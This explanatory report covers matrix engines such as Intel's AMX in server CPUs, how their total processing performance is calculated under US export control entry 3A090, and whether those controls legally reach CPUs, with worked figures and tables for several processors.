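# General-purpose CPUs with matrix engines and the regulation of AI compute

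## Matrix engines in server CPUs and the idea of governing AI through chips

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. Since 2023 Intel has sold server CPUs that contain a matrix engine, a hardware unit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Most of the computing time in AI models goes to this operation. A CPU with a matrix engine can therefore do some of the work that data centres usually run on AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

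In the same years, governments began to regulate AI through the chips it runs on. The best-known example is the export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, introduced in 2022 and expanded in 2023 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Some CPUs exceed the thresholds as BIS wrote them, although the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University judges that BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs. This raises the technical question of how much AI work such CPUs could do and the political question of whether rules designed for accelerators can also govern them.

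### What CPUs do in a data centre

Most servers contain no accelerator. Their CPUs deliver web pages, run databases and host the virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. In an AI server, the CPU loads and prepares data, sends it to the accelerators and collects the results. According to CSET, a single CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips.

A CPU can also run a model by itself. According to CSET, designers now put matrix units into CPUs partly because sending data between chips takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for an answer, and partly because programmers find code that hands calculations to an accelerator harder to write than code that stays on the CPU. CSET gives two examples from the cloud business. Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeon server CPUs as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company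 Naver has moved certain AI applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons. Both examples concern inference, the running of a finished model, and CSET knew of little training on CPUs.

Intel (2022) estimated that Xeons made up 70 percent of the processors running AI inference in data centres at the end of 2021. The estimate comes from Intel's own market model, predates ChatGPT and counts processors, not the amount of arithmetic they did.

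### Why neural networks need matrix multiplication

Each layer of a neural network has a grid, or matrix, of numbers called weights. To compute one output of a layer, the processor multiplies every input by the matching weight and adds up the products. One multiplication followed by one addition is called a multiply-accumulate and counts as two operations. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiply-accumulates for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at one step. When many tokens pass through the layer together, their inputs also form a matrix, and the processor multiplies the two matrices.

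Matrix multiplication suits specialised hardware unusually well. Multiplying two N×N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations but involves only on the order of N² numbers (Kouya 2026, *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too*), so a processor can fetch a number once and use it many times. Short numbers help further because more of them fit in the cache, the fast memory on the chip. AI models still work with short numbers. Intel describes 8-bit integers (INT8) as a format for inference and BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, as accurate enough for most training.

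### One AMX instruction, step by step

Intel's matrix engine is called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Each core has eight AMX registers, called tiles, and a unit that multiplies them. Each tile holds 16 rows of 64 bytes, or one kilobyte.

Intel's *Code Sample* presents a minimal program. On Linux, the program first requests permission from the operating system to use the tiles, then sets their shapes and loads the data. The first tile holds a block of 8-bit numbers with 16 rows and 64 columns. The second tile has the same shape but represents a block with 64 rows and 16 columns. With real data, a program must first rearrange that second block in groups of four, as Kouya explains, but Intel's sample fills both inputs with the number 2, so the order makes no difference. A third tile holds the running result, a 16-by-16 block of 32-bit numbers. A single instruction multiplies the first two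 blocks and adds their product to the third.

Each of the 256 numbers in the result is a sum of 64 products, so the instruction performs 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-accumulates, or 32,768 operations. The remaining step is how often a core can start one. OmoriYu (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, takes the answer from Intel's optimisation manual: once every 16 clock cycles. (An instruction takes 52 cycles to finish, but several overlap.) The peak rate per core is therefore

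32,768 operations ÷ 16 cycles = 2,048 operations per cycle.

Intel states the same figure for 8-bit numbers. *GATEBLEED* (2025), a security study of AMX, gives 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle, which is the same rate because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. A 64-byte row holds 32 BF16 numbers instead of 64 8-bit numbers, so the peak with BF16 falls to 1,024 operations per cycle.

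An ordinary vector unit works along a row of numbers instead of across a block. The registers of AVX-512, the vector extension in the same Xeons, hold 512 bits, enough for 64 numbers of 8 bits. One instruction multiplies 64 pairs and adds up the products, for a total of 128 operations, and a core with two such units reaches 256 per cycle. AMX is in theory eight times as fast because it reuses its inputs. Each number takes part in 16 multiplications in a tile instruction, compared with one in a vector instruction. Intel also advertises a 16-fold gain for floating-point numbers, from 64 to 1,024 operations per cycle, but this compares 32-bit arithmetic on the vector unit with 16-bit arithmetic on AMX, so some of the gain comes from the shorter format.

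Programmers rarely write AMX code by hand. Intel has added AMX support to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software most developers use to build and run models, and says switching takes almost no effort.

Actual speeds are well below the peak, mainly because data must first be moved into the tiles. On a Xeon Gold 6526Y, a chip from 2023, Kouya measured about 5.7 trillion operations per second on one core when the data was in the nearest cache, which matches 2,048 operations per cycle at about 2.8 GHz. When the data came from main memory, the rate dropped to 0.73 trillion. All 32 cores of the two-chip server sustained at most 51.6 trillion on large matrices, 28 percent of what they would reach if each core ran at the 5.7 trillion rate.

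AMX's lead over vector instructions can also shrink as more cores are used. In a test by OmoriYu, AMX was 11.7 times as fast as AVX-512 on one core but only twice as fast on 112, probably because of clock speeds and unfinished software. *DualPace* (2026), a study of sharing language-model work between GPUs and CPUs, cites better results for whole chips, with 20 trillion floating-point operations per second on the first Xeon generation with AMX (up to 4.5 times the AVX-512 rate) and 40 trillion on the third (up to 9 times). The study also compared a small 12-core Xeon with an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU, on typical language-model layers. The CPU could be almost a hundred times slower than the GPU with vector instructions, and AMX reduced that to roughly ten times.

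### How Arm's extension differs

Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs and instruction sets to other chipmakers. Its matrix instructions are called the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), and the second version is SME2. *Arm Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) Introduction* (Xiu, 2024) lists the outer product as one of SME's main features. An SME instruction takes a column of numbers from one matrix and a row from the other, multiplies every number in the column by every number in the row, and adds the resulting grid of products to a two-dimensional store. Repeating this for each column and its matching row builds up the full matrix product. According to the University of Jena's course text *Scalable Matrix Extension*, the core must first enter a streaming mode, in which the usual vector instructions are unavailable.

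SME has no single throughput figure comparable to AMX's 2,048, because Arm lets each chip designer choose a vector length between 128 and 2,048 bits. Throughput grows with the square of that length, so a vector four times as long gives sixteen times the throughput. SME also speeds up some parts of a model more than others. *SMEPilot* (2026), a system for running language models on chips with SME, uses SME for some steps, the ordinary core for others and both at once for the rest.

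### Which server CPUs have a matrix engine

*A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture for Efficient GEMMs* (2025) observes that general-purpose processors are gradually gaining matrix instructions. Adoption is uneven among server CPUs, and the table covers the main families on sale in 2026.

| Server CPUs | Matrix engine | Main instructions for AI arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon with performance cores (Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids) | Yes, AMX | Tile instructions, AVX-512 |
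| Intel Xeon with efficiency cores (Sierra Forest, Clearwater Forest) | No | AVX2, with 256-bit vectors |
| AMD EPYC 9004 and 9005 | No | AVX-512 |
| Amazon Graviton4, Google Axion, Microsoft Cobalt 100 | No SME | Arm vector instructions |
| AmpereOne | No SME | Arm vector instructions |
| Chinese designs (Loongson, T-Head, HiSilicon and others) | Depends on the model | Varies with the instruction set |

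A Xeon's product name and core count don't reliably indicate whether it has AMX, Intel's matrix engine. According to heise online's *Clearwater Forest comes as Xeon 6+ with up to 288 cores*, the Xeon 6 range includes both Granite Rapids, with up to 128 performance cores, and Sierra Forest, with up to 144 smaller, simpler efficiency cores. Of the two, only Granite Rapids has AMX. Clearwater Forest, which Intel launched in 2026 as Xeon 6+, has up to 288 cores. But an Intel spokesperson confirmed in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ 'Clearwater Forest' puts 18A in the data center* that the chip supports nothing beyond AVX2, which rules out AMX.

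AMD, Intel's main rival in servers, has relied on vector units. Intel used this difference in its marketing, and the benchmarks in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Claims Sapphire Rapids up to 7X Faster Than AMD EPYC Genoa* ran on AMX. Intel is also adding number formats to AMX, and a reference manual from Intel (2026) describes instructions for 8-bit floating-point numbers in future processors.

A recent Arm core may lack SME even though the architecture offers it. Kouya lists Apple's M4-class cores and Arm's C1-class cores, which are designed for personal computers and phones, as the ones that ship with SME2 in 2026. Cloud companies design their own server chips around other Arm cores. Graviton4 and the first Axion chips use Neoverse V2, and Cobalt 100 uses Neoverse N2. Neither core has SME.

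These cores do have a small matrix instruction that runs in the ordinary vector unit. It performs 32 multiply-accumulates at a time, compared with 16,384 for an AMX tile instruction. Kouya tried the same instruction on an Nvidia GB10, a chip whose 20 Arm cores also lack SME, and sustained 6.5 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of the result on the 32 Xeon cores. It makes sense to leave this instruction out when counting CPUs with matrix engines, since it adds no separate unit and comparatively little speed.

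No generalization covers all Chinese server CPUs, because their makers use different designs. T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, built its Yitian 710 on the Neoverse N2 core, so that chip has no SME. Loongson uses its own instruction set, with 256-bit vectors in its current server chips. HiSilicon, which belongs to Huawei, designs its own Arm-compatible cores for its Kunpeng processors, and Arm compatibility alone does not establish whether a given model supports SME.

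### Governing AI through chips

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips that companies use to train and run it ("compute" is short for computing power). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case for it at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start with the data, algorithms and compute that go into an AI model, and the people who combine them. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and few companies can make good ones.

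The 19 authors describe several ways governments could use control over chips. Governments could see who is building what if cloud companies reported large training runs or an international registry recorded who owns AI chips. They could also steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, as they already do with subsidies and export controls. More speculative ideas include hardware that starts a risky training run only when several parties agree. The authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable, but they agree on four properties that make it feasible to govern AI through compute.

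Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, with power lines and cooling equipment to match. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, but acknowledges that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what runs there, since most do AI and non-AI work side by side.

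Compute is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip has a fixed capacity, so the time it spends on one user's calculation is unavailable to anyone else. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips, and chipmakers publish how many operations per second their chips perform, how much memory they have and how fast they exchange data. A regulator can set a threshold in these units. The US export rules use a score called "total processing performance", which combines a chip's peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it multiplies.

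The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared. A rule that binds these few companies affects nearly every buyer. Of the inputs the paper rates, only compute scores high on all four properties.

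Sastry and colleagues define AI chips as high-end, data-centre-grade chips "targeted at AI use cases", and they recommend excluding non-AI compute from governance, partly to protect privacy. They also focus more on the development of models than on their use, because a single copy of a finished model needs so little compute that regulators would struggle to find it. A Xeon with AMX is hard to classify under this approach. It is a data-centre chip with a unit for AI arithmetic, but Intel also sells it for general computing, and its AI use so far has been mostly inference.

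Server CPUs therefore test each of the four properties. Detection is easier when the chips in a building have one main use, but a hall full of CPUs may be running payrolls or a language model. Exclusion works best before a sale, but CPUs with matrix engines have been on general sale since 2023 and have a great many owners. On measurement, CSET notes that CPU makers rarely publish operations per second, and that anyone calculating the figure must choose between a chip's base clock and its faster boost clock. The supply chain is harder to characterise. More companies design server CPUs than leading AI accelerators, and Intel makes many of its chips in its own factories, yet nearly all CPU designers depend on instruction sets or core designs from Intel, AMD, Arm or a vendor of the open RISC-V architecture.

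## How a CPU scores on total processing performance

Exporters compare a chip's total processing performance (TPP) with thresholds in 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips in the US control list. For a CPU with AMX, Intel's matrix engine, TPP takes one line to calculate, but the result depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. For some large Xeons, that choice determines which threshold the chip reaches.

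### The definition

The full wording is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints 3A090 with its technical notes. There BIS defines the score as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Chipmakers who advertise a speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) have normally done this doubling already, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the bit length. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

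The bit length used in the score is that of the longest input to the multiplication, not that of the running total. AMX multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products into 32-bit totals, so this counts as an 8-bit operation. Using the total's 32 bits by mistake would make the score four times too high.

Many chips handle several number formats at different speeds. For these chips, the exporter calculates a score for each format and compares the highest with the thresholds.

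BIS also excludes gains from sparsity. Some accelerators can skip zeros in a matrix if the zeros follow a set pattern, and their makers often advertise the higher speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, twice the speed on ordinary, dense matrices. The score uses only the dense figure of 1,979 trillion and comes to about 15,800. AMX has no such mode, so the exclusion does not affect the scores of Xeons.

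Performance density is TPP divided by what BIS calls the "applicable die area", in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large processor often has several in one package. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Leading chipmakers moved to these transistors at about the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, so practically all the logic in a current server CPU counts. Memory stacks in the same package do not count because they are not logic dies.

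### The thresholds

3A090 has an upper tier, paragraph a, and a lower tier, paragraph b. A chip can enter each tier in two ways.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The density figures make it harder to get around the 4,800 line by buying many small, efficient chips instead. They also let a chip that scores below 4,800 stay out of the lower tier if its logic dies cover enough area. A chip that scores exactly 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres, and one that scores just under 4,800 needs more than 3,000.

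A chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 falls under the rule only if its performance density is at least 3.2, which requires less than 750 square millimetres of logic. The biggest server CPUs have about twice that area or more, so in practice the rule can first apply to a large CPU at a score of 2,400. The 1,600 threshold matters mainly for compact accelerators.

The score applies to each chip rather than to the whole computer. BIS has separate entries for computers, but classifies them by whether they contain a chip that meets the parameters of 3A090. If a manufacturer puts two CPUs that score 2,000 each on the same board, their scores are not added together.

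### The wording in force in late 2026

The present structure of 3A090 dates from 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replaced the original version with simpler paragraphs, partly to make the calculation easier. BIS has amended the surrounding rules several times since it reprinted the entry in February 2025, without changing the thresholds. In April 2026, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) changed only a date in a note about chip designers.

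The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a much larger rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, and adds licence requirements for several countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new TPP or density threshold for chips among the main changes.

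Under the November rule, exporters now also need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H100s provide that much.

### A short formula for AMX

The peak rate of AMX is 2,048 operations per core per clock cycle with 8-bit numbers. A core running at 1 GHz goes through a billion cycles per second and so performs 2.048 trillion operations. Multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives 16.384. For the whole chip,

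TPP = cores × GHz × 16.384.

AMX runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, 1,024 operations per cycle, but each operation is multiplied by 16 instead of 8. The product is again 16,384 per cycle, so both formats give the same score. This is true of any processor whose speed halves when the bit length doubles. If Intel runs AMX's planned 8-bit floating-point format at the 8-bit integer rate, the new format won't change the score either.

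Dividing the thresholds by 16.384 turns them into core-gigahertz, the number of cores times the clock speed:

- TPP 4,800 is about 293 core-gigahertz.
- TPP 2,400 is about 146 core-gigahertz.
- TPP 1,600 is about 98 core-gigahertz.

A CPU needs a high core count as well as a matrix engine to come near the thresholds. With every core at 3 GHz, a Xeon needs 33 cores to reach 1,600, 49 to reach 2,400 and 98 to reach 4,800. Many Xeons with AMX have far fewer cores. The 16-core Xeon Gold 6526Y, on which Kouya measured AMX, scores about 730 at its base clock of 2.8 GHz and would have to run at 6.1 GHz to reach even 1,600.

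CPUs without a matrix engine need far more cores. A core with two 512-bit vector units performs 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, an eighth of the AMX rate, so the multiplier falls from 16.384 to 2.048. A CPU then needs 1,172 core-gigahertz to reach 2,400, or about 390 cores at 3 GHz. Longer formats again give the same result, since such a core performs 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, and 64 × 32 and 256 × 8 are both 2,048. When formats tied in CSET's analysis of chip data sheets, CSET listed the 32-bit format.

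BIS adds up the scores of all "processing units" on a chip, but its technical note does not define the term. If each core is one unit, the AMX figure is the core's score. If the matrix engine and the vector units in a core are counted separately and added, the multiplier rises by an eighth, to 18.432. CSET uses a single rate per core. For most Xeons the difference does not change the tier, but it can for a chip already close to a threshold.

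### Scores of six processors

The table applies these multipliers to five server CPUs and includes the H100 for comparison. Where two values appear, the first is for the base clock, which the manufacturer guarantees under a normal heavy load. The second is for the all-core turbo, the highest speed the manufacturer advertises for all cores at once. Core counts and clocks come from the manufacturers' specifications. The Xeon die areas are approximate.

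| Processor | Cores | Clock (GHz) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier on the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8480+ (4th generation) | 56 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 1,835 / 2,753 | 1,600 | 1.1 / 1.7 | None / lower |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ (5th generation) | 64 | 1.9 / 2.9 | 1,992 / 3,041 | 1,530 | 1.3 / 2.0 | None / lower |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.0 / 3.2 | 4,194 / 6,711 | 2,300 | 1.8 / 2.9 | Lower / upper |
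| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 2.25 / 3.35 | 885 / 1,317 | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Amazon Graviton4 | 96 | 2.8 | 551 | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | n/a | n/a | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper |

"Tier on the numbers" means only that a chip's score and density fall within the ranges in 3A090. Whether 3A090 covers CPUs at all is a separate legal question.

The EPYC 9965 has three times as many cores as the Xeon 8592+ but scores less than half as much because it has no matrix engine. Even if all 192 cores could run at 3.7 GHz, the top speed AMD advertises for a single core, the score would be about 1,450. A chip that scores below 1,600 is outside both tiers at any density, so the table leaves out the EPYC 9965's die area.

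The Graviton4 figure assumes that each of the four vector units in a core can start one of Arm's small matrix instructions every cycle. Each core then performs 256 operations per cycle, the same as a core with two 512-bit units. Graviton4 scores lower than the EPYC mainly because it has half as many cores.

On the all-core figures, the 6980P scores about two fifths as much as the H100. It scores more than twice as much as Intel's previous-generation 8592+, and nearly all of the increase comes from doubling the cores, since the AMX rate per core stayed the same.

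### Which clock speed counts

Each of the three Xeons in the table changes tier depending on which clock speed is used in the calculation. The 6980P reaches a total processing performance of 4,800 at 2.29 GHz, between its base clock of 2.0 GHz and its all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz. The 8592+ changes tier at about 2.3 GHz, where its performance density reaches 1.6, and the 8480+ does the same at about 2.8 GHz.

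Total processing performance is usually easy to calculate for a GPU. Nvidia's data sheets, for example, list a peak speed for each number format, which an exporter can multiply by the bit length. Most CPU makers publish clock speeds and core counts instead. CSET found a published TOPS figure for only a few of the CPUs in its data, including Nvidia's Grace CPU Superchip and the Prodigy processors of the start-up Tachyum.

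In the technical note, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to calculate the rate at its "maximum value theoretically possible". It then equates the rate with the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip in its documentation. For an H100, both instructions lead to the same number. For a Xeon, the second can't be applied if Intel has claimed no total, and it is unclear which maximum BIS means in the first.

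At least four of a Xeon's clock speeds could be used to calculate its TPP. The base clock is the easiest to defend as a speed the chip will sustain, but a chip that routinely runs faster has a higher theoretical maximum. The all-core turbo is the highest speed that Intel advertises for the whole chip, though it applies to ordinary instructions. The fastest clock at which all cores can run AMX may be lower, because Xeons slow down under heavy AMX work to stay within their power limits. The fourth option is to assume that every core runs at the top speed of a single core. That speed is 3.9 GHz for the 6980P, which gives a TPP of about 8,200, but Intel does not rate the chip to run all its cores that fast.

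CSET uses the all-core turbo where the manufacturer publishes one and the base clock otherwise. Owners can overclock some CPUs beyond the all-core turbo, but CSET disregards this because the rule relies on advertised values. Of the four options, the all-core turbo seems to fit the rule's wording best. It is a maximum, the manufacturer advertises it, and all the processing units can run at it together, which matters because BIS adds up their scores. The drawback of falling back to the base clock is that two similar chips can receive quite different scores in CSET's data merely because only one manufacturer published an all-core turbo.

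Using this method, CSET concluded that 13 of Intel's data-centre Xeons appear to fall in the range where exporters to China may need an expedited licence. The count depends heavily on which clock speed is used, and at base clocks neither the 8480+ nor the 8592+ would fall in that range. CSET has asked BIS to issue a standard way to calculate TOPS for CPUs, partly because chip factories also need one to check whether a customer's design falls under the controls.

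The chip's own designer often chooses the clock speed used to calculate TPP. Under the rules for chip factories and packaging companies, an advanced logic chip counts as a 3A090.a item unless the company can show otherwise. One way is to provide a data sheet or statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS has approved. For a chip like the 6980P, the designer could get a score below 4,800 by using the base clock but not the all-core turbo, and could cite a sentence in the technical note to support either choice.

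Counting the vector units separately would raise the 6980P's TPP at the base clock from 4,194 to 4,719, still just short of 4,800.

A manufacturer could also lower the score by capping the chip's clock speed or switching off AMX. A 6980P capped at 2.28 GHz would score about 4,780. If the vector units are counted as well, the cap would have to be about 2.03 GHz to keep the score below 4,800. Switching off AMX would lower the score much further, to about 840 at 3.2 GHz with only the vector units left. CSET expects US companies to sell CPUs with disabled extensions in China if the controls continue to apply. Intel has already disabled a vector extension in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode (the low-level software inside a processor) and later by physically fusing it off.

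### Why CPUs have a low density

The H100 has almost seven times as much TPP per square millimetre as the 6980P does at its all-core turbo. Most of a data-centre GPU's die is used for parallel arithmetic. A CPU core devotes much of its area to running varied programs quickly, with circuits that predict branches, reorder instructions and keep data close by. The AMX unit is added to this kind of core. The CPU dies also hold memory controllers, connections to other devices and large caches. The 6980P has 504 megabytes of shared cache, compared with 50 megabytes in the H100.

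The 6980P consists of three compute dies of roughly 600 square millimetres each and two smaller dies for input and output. All five count towards the applicable die area, because even the older process Intel uses for the input and output dies produces non-planar transistors. These two dies do no AI arithmetic, so including them lowers the performance density at the all-core turbo from about 3.7 to 2.9.

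No Xeon in the table comes close to the density of 5.92 in paragraph a.2, so a large CPU can enter the upper tier only with a TPP of at least 4,800. Adding silicon lowers a CPU's density, which can take it out of the lower tier but not the upper one, because density no longer matters once TPP reaches 4,800.

The margins in the lower tier are narrow. At the all-core turbo, the 8480+ would drop out of the tier if its logic dies covered more than about 1,720 square millimetres, only 8 percent above the estimate in the table. For the 6980P at its base clock, the limit is about 2,620 square millimetres, 14 percent above the estimate. Manufacturers do not always publish die areas, and CSET left the density blank for some chips because it could not find one. Without the die area, an outsider who knows a CPU's exact core count and clock may still be unable to tell whether it falls in the lower tier.

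### What the score leaves out

TPP measures a chip's theoretical maximum speed at multiplication. For a CPU, according to CSET, this assumes adequate cooling, data that is already in the registers, operations that do not depend on each other and memory that never causes a delay. Actual programs fall short of this maximum, as Kouya's measurements of AMX showed. BIS chose theoretical values for all chips. Exporters can calculate these without running a benchmark, but the gap between theoretical and actual speed varies by chip.

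The largest omission from TPP is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its main memory, which often limits how fast it can run a language model. The 6980P reads up to about 845 gigabytes per second with the fastest memory modules it supports, and the H100 reads about 3,350. The H100's lead is therefore about a factor of 4 in bandwidth, compared with 2.4 in TPP. TPP also omits memory capacity, where the CPU is ahead because it can have terabytes of memory in a server, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes.

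Two Intel chips from 2023 show how far the score can depart from usefulness for AI. The Xeon Max 9480 and the 8480+ both have 56 AMX cores, but to ease the memory bottleneck, Intel gave the Max 9480 high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use. This memory can deliver more than a terabyte per second, compared with about 300 gigabytes per second for the 8480+. But the Max 9480 has a lower all-core turbo, 2.6 GHz instead of 3.0 GHz, so it scores 2,385, while the 8480+ scores 2,753. At these clock speeds, the Max 9480 stays just below the 2,400 line despite its faster memory, and the 8480+ falls in the lower tier.

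TPP also leaves out the connections between chips, although training a large model depends on them. The 2022 version of 3A090 included a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading GPUs with slower links, and BIS dropped the test in 2023. A Xeon and an accelerator with the same TPP would get the same treatment today, even if hundreds of the accelerators could work together far more efficiently than the Xeons.

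BIS has since used a memory test elsewhere in its rules. In January 2026 it began to review some applications to export chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. All the processors in the table are under both limits. The bandwidth limit affects how BIS treats a licence application, but not whether a chip falls under 3A090.

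## When the law treats a CPU as a controlled AI chip

Some Xeons exceed the thresholds in 3A090, but an exporter also has to decide whether 3A090 covers CPUs. When CSET examined the question, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken no public position. The answer affects whether a company can freely ship an ordinary server to China. Since November 2026, it has also affected how much computing power a cloud provider in a third country can rent to Chinese customers.

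### Whether 3A090 covers CPUs

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied 3A090 to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the performance thresholds. A CPU is a digital processing unit in any ordinary sense, and the entry doesn't require a chip to be mainly for AI. On this reading, a CPU that reaches the thresholds needs the same permission as a GPU.

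The doubt comes from a note that gives examples of the chips in 3A090, including GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, application-specific chips and several other types, but not CPUs. A similar note for 3A991.p, which covers a much wider range of less powerful chips for anti-terrorism reasons, does list CPUs. BIS updated the two entries together. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to control CPUs under 3A090 or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years.

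If BIS left CPUs out on purpose, Intel could argue that the entry isn't meant to cover a Xeon. But if BIS simply thought CPUs were too slow to matter, it had no reason to list them, and we can't infer anything from their absence about a CPU that has since become fast enough.

The background to the 2023 rule suggests that BIS had chips other than CPUs in mind. It wanted to reach chips below the 2022 thresholds that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and hardly anyone was training large models on CPUs.

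The wording suggests that 3A090 covers CPUs. The note says that the chips in 3A090 "include" those on the list, and "include" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. BIS was also explicit when it wanted to leave products out. It told one commenter that the controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment, and it wrote an exclusion for certain chips that are not for data centres, but it wrote none for CPUs. CSET concludes that a CPU above the thresholds triggers the licence requirement whatever BIS intended, and an exporter who assumes otherwise is taking a considerable risk.

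The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since had opportunities to settle the point, but neither the summary of its November 2026 rule nor the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions CPUs. A company can ask BIS to classify a particular product, though the ruling applies only to that product.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

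One exclusion in 3A090 covers chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800, which includes some CPUs. BIS added it to keep the thresholds from gradually covering more consumer chips.

Because of the word "or", a chip is excluded from 3A090 only if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The phrase does not mention AI, so a Xeon that Intel promotes for databases and web servers counts as a data-centre chip just as an H100 does.

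The table shows what the 2023 rule required for exports to China.

| Position in 3A090 | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, TPP of 4,800 or more | Full licence | Notification |
| Upper tier because of density, TPP below 4,800 | Full licence | Outside 3A090 |
| Lower tier | Notification | Outside 3A090 |

Intel's workstation processors are a borderline case. The Xeon w9-3495X has 56 cores with AMX, like the 8480+ server processor. The w9-3495X can't reach a TPP of 4,800 at any clock speed Intel advertises, so it stays outside 3A090 if it counts as a workstation chip, which is how Intel markets it. But the two processors share a core design, and BIS could argue that Intel designed the silicon for data centres and then sold some of it for workstations.

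### Why a Xeon can fall under an encryption heading

Exporters often classify processors by their encryption functions instead of their arithmetic. Entry 5A002 covers computers and components that can keep data confidential with strong encryption, such as symmetric encryption with a key longer than 56 bits. Modern server CPUs have instructions for encryption. Mass-market products that meet certain conditions fall under a less restrictive entry, 5A992.

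In 2022, BIS extended the licence requirement to anything elsewhere on the control list that met the performance parameters of 3A090, so that a powerful AI chip could not avoid the new controls by being classified under an encryption entry. Companies objected that two chips could now have the same classification but need different licences, and that their compliance systems could not distinguish them.

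The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2023 by adding a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine entries, including 5A002 and 5A992. A mass-market encryption chip that reaches the thresholds now belongs in 5A992.z and needs the same permission as a chip in 3A090. The exclusion for chips that are not for data centres applies here too.

The .z paragraphs weaken the argument that CPUs are exempt. They refer to the performance parameters of 3A090 and not to its list of examples, so a CPU in 5A992 could meet the test for 5A992.z even if it is not the kind of chip that 3A090 describes. Intel could reply that BIS created these paragraphs only to make chips it already controlled easier to identify. That is a reasonable account of their purpose, but the text does not limit them to chips that were already controlled.

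The 2023 rule moved computers with controlled chips into .z paragraphs, which accidentally removed some older licence requirements for shipments to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restored those requirements the following April.

Entry 4A090 and some of the .z paragraphs also cover computers that contain even one chip above the thresholds. A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products with a single controlled chip, but BIS refused because companies could use the exemption to get around the controls. If the 6980P is a controlled chip, every general-purpose server built around it is controlled too.

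BIS does not classify network security appliances or DNA sequencing appliances as computers, and it tells exporters to decide what kind of equipment they have without regard to the chip inside. A Xeon could therefore bring a rack server under 4A090 but not a DNA sequencer that contains the same chip.

### How the manufacturers classify their CPUs

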